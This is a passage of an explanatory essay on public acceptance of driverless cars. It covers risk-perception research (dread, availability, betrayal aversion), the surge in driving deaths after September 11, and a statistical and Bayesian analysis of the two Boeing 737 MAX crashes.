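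This kind of analysis cannot show that low trust causes people to reject the risk, because the students answered all the questions at the same time. They might also have trusted the driverless taxi less because they doubted the researchers' statement that it was as safe as an average driver. They have years of experience with human taxi drivers and none with the imaginary car. Someone who demands a car five times as safe may partly be allowing for the possibility that the stated figure is wrong. That would be a reasonable precaution, and better evidence should reduce it.

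In a final study, 120 young South Koreans read about a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They gave it about the same ratings for trust and acceptable risk as the earlier group had given the human-driven taxi, though they still feared it more. This suggests that a fivefold improvement is roughly enough. The researchers tested no smaller improvement, so a taxi twice as safe might have received similar ratings.

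Liu, Wang and Vincent do not want regulators to adopt their figure as it stands, and they suggest looking for a middle ground. They accept that requiring it could keep life-saving cars off the road and prevent the driving experience needed to improve them.

### Drivers who rate themselves above average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked whether people compare a driverless car with the average driver or with themselves. Their three studies had 4,566 American participants in total.

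The first was a nationally representative survey of 1,745 people. Half of them said what percentage of the average driver's accidents a driverless car from Uber or Lyft would have to avoid before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Everyone also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

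Shariff and colleagues attributed these results to two known biases. One is the better-than-average effect, in which most people think they are better than average at common tasks. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. Consistent with algorithm aversion, when the stated safety was 75% or 90% above average, fewer people would ride in a driverless car than with an equally safe human driver.

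The scale in this study started at zero, so nobody could rate themselves worse than average, and the researchers suspected that many people had read it as a percentile. They therefore asked 896 other people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76%. This survey was also flawed, because the question about the car introduced safety as a lower lifetime risk of dying, but respondents had to answer with a percentile.

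The third study tried to correct people's opinions of their own driving. The researchers explained the better-than-average effect to about half of 1,925 online participants, using driving as one of the examples. Those participants placed themselves around the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for those who had not read the explanation. They also demanded less of human drivers. But the study detected no difference in how safe the two groups wanted driverless cars to be.

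That result counts against overconfidence as the main reason for people's high demands. If people wanted a very safe car because they thought they were very safe drivers, rating their own driving lower should have reduced the demand. Shariff and colleagues concluded that overconfidence and the demand for safety may not be closely linked as cause and effect. The earlier correlation may come partly from how people use rating scales, since someone who answers near the top of one may do the same on the next.

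Goodall reviews a survey by the psychologist Michael Nees that had a similar result. Nees asked 504 people how a driverless car should rank among human drivers before being allowed on public streets, and most chose somewhere between the 95th and 99th percentiles. Goodall suggests that respondents may want a car as good as the best human driver, regardless of how well they think they drive themselves.

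### When most drivers really are better than average

Some of what looks like bias is accurate, because a few drivers with many crashes can leave most drivers safer than average. Suppose that 100 drivers cover the same distance, and that 90 of them have 1 crash per million miles while the other 10 have 11. The mean is (90 × 1 + 10 × 11) / 100, or 2 crashes per million miles, so 90% of the drivers are safer than average. A car 10% safer than the mean would have 1.8 crashes per million miles, 80% more than the 90 safer drivers. It would need to be 50% safer than the mean to match them.

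This makes the 66% answer look less absurd. If everyone drove like the 90 careful drivers, the crash rate would halve, from 2 per million miles to 1, so any careful driver who answered "50%" would be right. If the 10 dangerous drivers had 21 crashes per million miles instead of 11, the correct answer would be 67%.

The percentile answers are harder to defend, because no more than half of drivers can be better than the median, however uneven the crash rates are. Half of the people in the second study placed themselves at the 76th percentile or higher, but only about a quarter of drivers can rank that high. Unless these people were unusually safe drivers, at least a quarter of them overrated themselves.

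Crash risk also varies in real driving, though the evidence is clearer that it depends on how people drive on a given trip than on who they are. Using a study that recorded over 3,500 American drivers with cameras and sensors in their cars, Goodall calculated that sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving has a crash rate 33% below the average for all driving. A car that was only 10% safer than average would therefore crash about 35% more often than someone driving that way. But people drove that well only about a fifth of the time and were distracted in more than half of the recorded samples, so drivers who compare the car with their own best driving are using a standard they usually don't meet.

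Who switches to the car also matters for RAND's argument. If each of the 100 imaginary drivers covers a million miles, they have 200 crashes between them. If all of them switch to a car that is 10% safer than average, the total falls to 180. If only the 10 dangerous drivers switch, it falls to 108, but if only the 90 careful ones do, it rises to 272. A careful driver who turns the car down is therefore safer and keeps others on the road safer too. Ideally, the dangerous drivers would switch first. There is some hope of this because Shariff and colleagues found that the minority who admit to being below-average drivers set lower safety thresholds, although people judge their own driving poorly.

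Arithmetic explains only some of the strict demands for safety. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, even though it was more likely to leave them unprotected. They seem to have cared about the source of the harm as well as its probability. People may likewise judge a death caused by faulty software differently from one caused by a careless driver. Dread and the memory of particular accidents probably also make people stricter.

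None of this refutes RAND's case for early introduction. In RAND's first future, most buyers are sceptical at the start, and driverless cars become far more than 10% safer long before they cover most of the miles. If 11% of Americans were willing to ride in the first cars, that would be plenty for a small fleet. The backlash that Kalra mentioned is a more serious danger. Liu, Wang and Vincent also raise it, arguing that people overreact to crashes involving driverless cars and that an early launch would lead to more such crashes.

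### Polls and passengers

A car four to five times as safe as human drivers would have 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo has reached that level for injury crashes but has not yet shown it for deaths, about which the survey respondents were strictest. If people's comfort depended mainly on the injury rate, many should be comfortable by now.

In February, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of American adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable, while only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that 73% of people in Britain are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest figure in the survey.

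Many respondents to these polls have probably never seen Waymo's record, and a general question about driverless cars covers every company, so the polls do not show that people know the record and reject it. People may also want more than a low crash rate. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of driverless cars but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

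Opinion can also change faster than the crash record. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the share of Americans afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to Shariff and colleagues. Fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla received heavy coverage during that period. The share later fell, then rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that it was about six in ten in 2025, and that 13% of drivers said they would trust a driverless car, up from 9% a year earlier. The survey sampled 888 adults, so chance could account for most of the increase in trust.

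Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that Americans became more comfortable with fully automated trains over those years but less comfortable with driverless taxis. A general dislike of machines is therefore not enough to explain these trends. Malfunction was their most common worry at every level of automation.

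People's use of driverless cars is only loosely connected to what they tell pollsters. When YouGov asked Americans to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same price and convenience, 78% chose the human. But a company needs only a small minority of the public to fill its cars. GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), a market research article, cites an estimate of 1.3 million driverless taxi rides a month. Even if all of them were in the United States, that would be about one ride a month for every 200 adults. People can also use a service they have doubts about. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) reported that Americans' impression of Waymo was getting worse while more of them were considering using it.

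There is little good evidence on whether riding in a driverless car changes people's minds, because so few people have done it. Los Angeles is one of Waymo's main markets, yet only 5% of the 1,280 county residents in a University of Southern California survey had recently used a driverless ride service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). That is about 64 people, so any percentage for riders alone could be off by around 12 percentage points.

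An AAA survey found that drivers whose own cars have features such as automatic emergency braking were 68% more likely than other drivers to trust partly automated cars, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. But people who already like the technology are more likely to buy such a car, just as they are more likely to order a driverless taxi. To measure the effect of riding itself, researchers would have to offer rides to people picked at random and compare their later opinions with those of people who received no offer.

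## Why rare accidents weigh heavily: nuclear power, flying and airbags

The ten-point rise in Americans' fear of driverless cars in early 2018 followed two fatal crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California a few days later. F&I and Showroom's *AAA* (2018), a trade magazine's account of the poll, reports that 63% of adults would feel less safe sharing the road with a self-driving car. About 100 people die on American roads a day, so the two deaths hardly changed the national total. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly to older technologies.

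### Nuclear power, dread and signal value

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to infer how much risk a society accepts in return for a benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly instead. In their 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and motor vehicles to skiing and food colouring. The members generally thought the existing risks were too high, as the respondents in Tianjin did forty years later.

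The participants also rated each risk on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) compares the League's ranking with that of professional risk assessors. The League ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk of the 30, while the professionals ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The professionals' ratings closely followed annual deaths, but the League's followed them only loosely.

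League members typically estimated that nuclear power caused about 20 deaths in an average year, the lowest estimate for anything on the list. For a disastrous year they typically multiplied that by about 100, which gives 2,000 deaths, at a time when cars killed about 50,000 Americans every year. By these estimates, nuclear power would kill far fewer people than cars even if every year were disastrous. Some members expected a much larger catastrophe, which the typical answer doesn't reflect, but expected deaths alone can't explain the ranking.

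The researchers then looked at how the scales overlapped. People who rate a hazard as uncontrollable usually rate it as involuntary too, so a single dimension can represent both. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such dimensions, produced two main ones in later studies with up to 90 hazards and 18 scales. "Dread" combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" reflects how new, hard to observe and poorly understood a hazard is, and how slowly its harm appears. Nuclear power scored high on both.

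The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Dread predicted these wishes better than death counts did. Because these are correlations between average ratings, they help explain why the public treats reactors differently from bicycles, but they are less useful for explaining why one person fears reactors more than her neighbour does.

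In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Yet the accident led to stricter and more expensive regulation throughout the industry and strengthened opposition to reactors in other countries. Nobody could have predicted these effects from the number of casualties. The accident was not the only cause of the industry's decline, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before it happened.

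Slovic explained this by the accident's signal value, which is how much people think it reveals about future accidents. A train crash that kills dozens has little signal value, because people already know that trains sometimes crash and roughly why. A small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that the experts don't fully understand what they have built and that something worse may follow. Hazards that score high on both dread and unknown have the most signal value.

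Driverless cars are new, their passengers can't control them, and pedestrians never agreed to share a street with them. No single car can kill thousands of people, which should limit how much people dread them. But the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in the rest. It is therefore sensible to treat a crash as a warning about the whole fleet, and people who do so are sometimes right, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

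### Ease of recall and the news

A rare accident can also make people misjudge how often such accidents happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "availability" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common events are easier to remember, but it fails when events are memorable for some other reason. When Slovic and his colleagues asked students and League members how often 41 causes of death occur, they overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma.

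News coverage can have the same effect when newspapers report a much larger share of one kind of accident than another. Suppose that human drivers in a city cover 100 times as many miles as a driverless fleet and have 10,000 crashes to the fleet's 10. The human crash rate is then ten times as high. If the local paper reports all 10 driverless crashes and only 10 of the human ones, a reader will remember the same number of each. A reader who then adjusts for mileage will be even further from the truth, concluding that the driverless cars are 100 times as dangerous.

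Events other than crashes also get this attention. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when several Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. Local news covered the stalled cars and a city supervisor called for a hearing, while the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes on an average day went unmentioned. Slotkin, who wants wider use of driverless cars, says little about the fact that many cars failed in the same way at the same time, which human drivers rarely do.

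News readers who don't know how many miles self-driving cars have travelled may also miss improvements in safety. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 75 self-driving car incidents that had produced 565 reports. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat, but the rate per mile of autonomous driving fell as companies drove more miles.

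The media also cover product launches and business deals. Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann (2026) collected 2,921 articles from popular European news sites in 2024 and 2025 for *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis*. The busiest day by far was 11 October 2024, after Tesla presented its planned driverless taxi. The sites published 53 articles that day, compared with a daily average of fewer than five. Most of the coverage was neutral in tone. Incidents and investigations made it more negative, but launches and business deals produced the largest peaks. Few Europeans had a driverless service nearby in those years, so coverage in Phoenix or San Francisco may well look different.

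### Flying after September 2001

The best-known evidence that ratings and recall change what people do comes from the months after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans stopped flying. Driving the same distance is much more dangerous. By one estimate, driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a non-stop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated how many people died on the road because they avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Air travel in the last three months of 2001 was between 12% and 20% lower than a year earlier, depending on the month. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so he looked for evidence of the switch in traffic data. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more than in the previous year. Afterwards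 the increase was about 3% for a full year, then fell back to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, the increase rose from 1% before the attacks to 5.2% in the first three months afterwards.

He then compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000, plus nine because the 2001 figures were already slightly higher. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

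The excess is about 125 fatal crashes a month, out of a monthly total of 2,500 to 3,500. In the baseline years, the most unusual figure for a given month typically differed from the average by about 115, so one month with this excess would mean little. But fatal crashes stayed above the baseline for twelve months in a row, until traffic returned to normal, which is hard to put down to chance.

Fear of flying may not explain all 1,595 deaths. Americans drove about two percentage points more than the earlier trend would suggest. If fatal crashes had risen in proportion, there would have been roughly 720 more in a year, about half of Gigerenzer's figure. Something else probably contributed, such as people driving worse under stress. New airport security also made flying slower, which gave people a reason to drive even if they weren't afraid.

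Estimates of the extra road deaths after September 11 depend heavily on the baseline. Gigerenzer's first estimate, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, was 353 in the last three months of 2001. Projecting the trend from earlier that year gives 1,018 for the same months, but most of those deaths were on local roads, where few people would be driving instead of flying. A reply under the same title raises the possibility that the argument commits the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. National figures can't show that the people who died were the ones who had given up flying. Gigerenzer said his figure was an estimate that could not rule out every alternative explanation.

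How people respond to an attack also depends on the alternatives they have. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and fatal crashes fell. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that after the London bombings of July 2005, people used the Underground less, and cycling and cycling accidents increased. In the United States, driving after the September 11 attacks rose most in states with more highway per inhabitant, and this mattered more than a state's distance from New York.

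The same reasoning applies to driverless taxis. If a frightening crash cut Waymo's mileage by a fifth for three months, and people made the same journeys in ordinary cars, human drivers would cover about 10 million more miles, based on the fleet's mileage in spring 2026. Over that distance, they would have about 12 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars if the IIHS comparison is right, and about 31 more if Waymo's own figures are right. If the passengers took the train instead, there would be far fewer extra injury crashes.

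### An airbag that can kill

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who study consumer decisions, reported experiments in 2003 in which people chose the more dangerous option even when given the exact probabilities. In one, participants chose between two equally priced cars with different airbags. In a serious accident, drivers with the first airbag had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them as it inflated.

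In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers would die with the first airbag and 101 with the second, one of them killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds of participants still preferred the options with the higher risk of death. The vaccine choice that Shariff and colleagues describe used the same percentages, and smoke alarms produced a similar result. The participants could do the arithmetic, since they chose the lower risk when offered 2% or 1.01% with no mention of a device that might harm its owner.

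Koehler and Gershoff called this betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something meant to protect us. Economists use the same term for a similar reaction to people. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that participants were generally less willing to take a gamble when the result depended on another person's trustworthiness than when it depended on chance, even though the odds and payoffs were identical.

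Later experiments tested what weakens betrayal aversion. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff report that people chose the safer product more often when they saw the risks drawn as a picture, when the product came with positive images, when the harm came from the device failing to act, or when they were choosing for someone else. These results suggest that emotion drives the aversion. But people with an intuitive style of thinking showed less of it, which is odd if it is simply a gut reaction that careful thought would correct.

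Real airbags killed people. Early models inflated with the same force in every crash, and as Slotkin recounts, the victims were most often children and small adults who sat too close to the dashboard. So airbags also transferred risk, reducing deaths overall but endangering some of the smallest passengers. The laboratory version leaves out this reason for parents to object. Regulators treated the few deaths that airbags caused as a separate problem. They kept the airbags but allowed manufacturers to reduce the force, and most new cars had the gentler design by 1998.

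Betrayal aversion could make people judge a death caused by faulty software especially harshly, because companies present driverless cars as safer than human drivers. People might judge it just as harshly even if they knew that the software had prevented many other deaths.

### Trust after a driverless-car crash

In *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, Park, Kim and Moon (2025) applied Slovic's approach to a 2019 survey of 2,000 people. Acceptance of the cars was related to how risky people thought the underlying technology was, how familiar they were with it and whether they felt good or bad about it. Like the taxi studies in China and South Korea, the survey can't separate cause from effect.

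Experiments are better at showing the effect of a single incident. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues showed people in Britain and Japan an animation of a driverless car being hit by a cyber attack during a journey. Before the attack, trust was higher among participants who had heard that the company was well prepared. After it, trust in the car and in the company fell sharply in both countries, though less when the company responded well. However, the study concerns hacking, where people can blame the attacker as well as the car or the company.

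One company's crash may also lower trust in its competitors. The most direct evidence is *Robotaxi Service Contradictions* (2026), a study by Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China, which found that when a smooth ride ended badly, users blamed driverless technology in general as well as the company that ran the service. Other research suggests that this happens more with machines than with people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) covered 13 studies of mistakes in government services, with 3,724 participants, and found that people generalised more widely from an algorithm's failure than from a human's. In the two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), one assistant's immoral act lowered opinions of the whole group, whether the assistant was human or AI. Once the researchers gave the assistant a name, the effect disappeared for humans but remained for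 AI.

Spillover also occurs outside automation. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal in 2015, three other German car brands lost an estimated 105,000 sales in the United States. Spillover can be reasonable, because a regulator that missed a dangerous fault in one company's cars may have missed faults in another's. People who don't know how two driverless systems differ also have little reason to trust one and not the other.

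The IIHS researchers write that two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence. Yet Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) reports that after the Cruise crash of October 2023, rival companies dismissed Cruise's troubles as self-inflicted and carried on. Waymo was expanding in San Francisco within weeks. One company's crash can therefore lower the trust people say they have in other companies without stopping those companies from growing. A better test of this effect would measure people's trust in a named company, and their use of its cars, before and after another company's crash.

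People can regain trust in an automated car after it fails. In *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers' trust in a partly automated car fell right after a failure, but recovered fully once the car was working reliably again. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite simulator research in which trust recovered only partly after a cyber attack. In both cases, people could watch the car perform well after the failure. Most of the public never rides in a driverless car, so they hear about the failure but don't see the uneventful trips that follow.

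### Mistakes or values

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards many of these reactions as probability neglect. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He draws on an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. They would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid an electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

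*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) found something similar. People watched videos of minor mishaps and rated how risky each situation was. Their ratings depended more than twice as much on how dangerous they thought an accident would be as on how likely they thought one was. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if the clips varied more in how dangerous an accident would be than in how likely one was, danger would have more influence even on someone who weighed both correctly.

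Sunstein argues that a government that regulates according to public fear will direct money and attention to the wrong hazards, and more people will die. He thinks it should consider the numbers first, although it can treat fear as a real harm and try to reduce it. Researchers quoted in Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* (2024) similarly say that people overestimate the risk of anything new or unfamiliar. Sunstein sees betrayal aversion as a sensible moral rule when, for example, punishing a guard who steals deters other guards. He thinks people misapply it to airbags, which punishment can't deter.

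Slovic thinks that the public's idea of risk is broader than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that a death count omits, such as whether people chose a risk, whether they can control it and whether those who bear it also benefit. These are questions of fairness, and an expert on reactors has no special authority to answer them. But he doesn't claim that the public is always right. In Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, he described the switch from planes to cars as possibly an extreme example of people relying on emotion to estimate risk.

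The two disagree most about betrayal and catastrophe, where feelings and values are hard to separate. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accepted Sunstein's claim that people often rely on moral rules of thumb but rejected his view of betrayal. They have a point, since someone may reasonably care about being able to trust a safety device as well as about surviving. It is harder to believe that this trust is worth 99 extra deaths in 10,000 accidents, particularly when a simple picture of the risks makes some people change their minds.

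Slovic's case is stronger for nuclear power than for flying. A traveller who drives from Boston to Los Angeles to stay safe has made a mistake by her own standards, because driving is more dangerous. Someone who opposes a reactor near her town may know that it will probably never hurt anyone, but object that her town bears the risk while other people get most of the electricity. More information would not answer that objection, though it could change the traveller's mind.

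Objections to driverless cars include both kinds. A passenger who avoids them because she remembers one crash, and instead takes a taxi with a more dangerous human driver, is like the traveller. A cyclist who never agreed to have the cars tested on her street is more like the reactor's neighbour, although she too would have reason to reconsider if they made her own journey safer, as Waymo's figures for cyclists suggest. UC San Diego researchers found in 2026 that worries about lost jobs also affect trust in driverless cars, and even a very low crash rate won't settle those worries.

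## The Boeing 737 MAX: two crashes as statistical evidence

Between October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Within eight days of the second crash, no airline was flying the model. The statistics largely support those who refused to board a 737 MAX in March 2019, although two crashes are a very small sample and the alarm could look like the fear of flying after September 11.

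### A system that depended on one sensor

The 737 MAX has human pilots, but its software could push the nose down without their command. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, and in some conditions they made the nose tend to rise. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), countered this by adjusting the tail when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, as *Software is infrastructure* (2025) explains. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly.

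Boeing counted on the pilots to recover. Most of them did not know MCAS existed, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

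Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to the older 737, since this spared airlines expensive simulator training. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the safety analysis.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both times, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

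### The FAA's forecast after the first crash

In early November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to handle a tail stabiliser that moves by itself, but the order did not mention MCAS. On 3 December FAA staff forecast that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be 15.4 more fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to The Columbian. That is about one crash every two years for 30 years. The forecast assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a false activation.

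The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) covers a later hearing, where the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, called the forecast risk unacceptable but said the agency had started to act on it. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten fatal accidents or fewer.

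Fifteen crashes is a low rate over so many flights, although the number may sound like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft. In March 2019, the 387 aircraft in service made about 8,600 flights a week, or roughly 1,150 a year each. If 4,800 aircraft flew that often for 30 years, they would make about 166 million flights, so the forecast amounts to 0.09 crashes per million flights. At that rate, the chance of a second MCAS crash within four and a half months of the first was only about 1%.

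The decision to keep flying was therefore defensible if the assumption about pilots was right. But if one crew in ten had failed to recover, the same method would have given about 154 crashes, and a chance of about 11% instead of 1%. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's method did not fully account for uncertainty in its results.

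### The order of the groundings

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX aircraft on the day of the second crash. China was the first country to ground the MAX, on 11 March, and its order covered 96 aircraft, about a quarter of the world fleet. Indonesia followed nine hours later. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and the European Union suspended MAX flights. That evening the FAA said that its review "shows no systemic performance issues" and that the review provided no basis for grounding the aircraft.

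Canada and the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March, and Japan and Russia did so the next day. By then Boeing had shown the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the Ethiopian aircraft's wing flaps were up, and MCAS operates only when they are. The FAA had waited for physical evidence of a common cause, while China had acted mainly on the resemblance between the crashes. The US transport department's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, as HSToday reports.

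### How unlikely two crashes were

To judge whether two crashes could have been bad luck, an analyst needs the usual accident rate and the number of flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) counts 51 fatal accidents among large commercial jets worldwide from 2009 to 2018. Airlines were then making about 25 million flights a year, so the rate was roughly 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights.

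Estimates of how many flights the MAX had made vary widely. The broadcaster KING 5 gave 650,000, while unofficial industry data in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* imply about a million. The 2021 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary* gives a rate of 7.12 fatal losses per million flights, which implies about 280,000 flights for two crashes. Boeing's figure is probably the most accurate, since the company gets flight data from the airlines. Using a round 500,000 is more cautious, because two crashes are less surprising over more flights.

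At the usual rate, 500,000 flights would produce 0.1 fatal accidents on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of none is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the chance of exactly one is 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 9.0%. The chance of two or more is therefore about 0.5%.

This calculation exaggerates the evidence, because nobody picked out the 737 MAX before it crashed. A reader asked the statistician Thomas Lumley a similar question, how rare it was for one airline to have two disasters within six months. Lumley (2014) thought the probability was not very low, and compared it to the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because there are 253 pairs who might. Similarly, if 20 ordinary aircraft types each made 500,000 flights, the chance that at least one would have two or more fatal accidents is 1 − 0.9953^20, or about 9%.

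| Flights before the grounding | Fatal accidents expected | Chance of two or more | Chance for at least one of 20 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280,000 | 0.06 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 500,000 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 650,000 | 0.13 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 1.8% | 30% |

There is no single correct number of types to use. Boeing's 2021 table lists 35, which would raise the 9% to 15%, but many of those entered service when all flying was more dangerous. Only six had made fewer than a million flights, including the MAX, which had two fatal crashes while the other five had none. Correcting for only those six types gives about 3%.

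The second crash alone needs less statistical correction than the two crashes together, because the Lion Air crash had already drawn attention to the MAX. The fleet made roughly 130,000 flights between the two crashes, and ordinary airliners would have had about a 2.6% chance of a fatal accident over that many flights.

Two crashes can show that a rate is probably too high, but they give only a vague idea of how high. For two crashes in 500,000 flights, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 crashes per million flights. The MAX could have been anywhere from a little over twice to about 70 times as dangerous as an ordinary airliner.

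A short record without crashes can show even less. The day after the Ethiopian crash, AirInsight (2019), an aviation consultancy's website, told nervous flyers to ignore the "noise" and pointed to 19,017 American MAX flights in 2018 without an incident. Even an aircraft that averaged four crashes per million flights would complete that many flights without a crash 93% of the time.

### What knowledge of the fault adds

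Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can combine the crash count with what people already knew about the aircraft. Suppose one new type in 100 has a fault that raises its rate to four crashes per million flights. A type with the fault has a 27% chance of exactly two crashes in 500,000 flights, compared with 0.45% for an ordinary type. Two crashes are therefore about 60 times as likely with the fault. This raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to about 60:99, a probability of 38%.

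This method needs no separate correction for choosing the MAX after it crashed, because the low starting probability already allows for all the sound types that might have crashed by chance. The result depends on the assumed crash rate. Four per million gives the largest possible ratio because it fits the record best, while two per million would give a ratio of about 40.

The similarity between the crashes is further evidence of a fault. In Boeing's 2021 summary, four of the 39 fatal accidents from 2011 to 2020 happened during the climb after the flaps were retracted, including both MAX crashes. Only two of the other 37 accidents happened at that stage, so an unrelated second crash would have matched the first about one time in 18. Including this similarity raises the probability of a fault from 38% to about 92%. On 11 March, outsiders knew only that both aircraft had crashed minutes after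 take-off, which is weaker evidence. An informed person could still believe the crashes were unrelated, as the former Boeing engineer Peter Lemme said he did in Scientific American's *Despite Similarities, Are the Two Recent 737 Max 8 Crashes a Coincidence?* (2019).

The FAA knew more than the public. By December it understood that a false reading had led MCAS to push the Lion Air aircraft down, and every other MAX had the same software. Suppose an official who knew this thought there was a 50% chance that the fault would cause four crashes per million flights. A second crash within 130,000 flights was about 16 times as likely at that rate as at the usual rate, so after it happened the official should have raised the probability to 94%, even before comparing the two flights.

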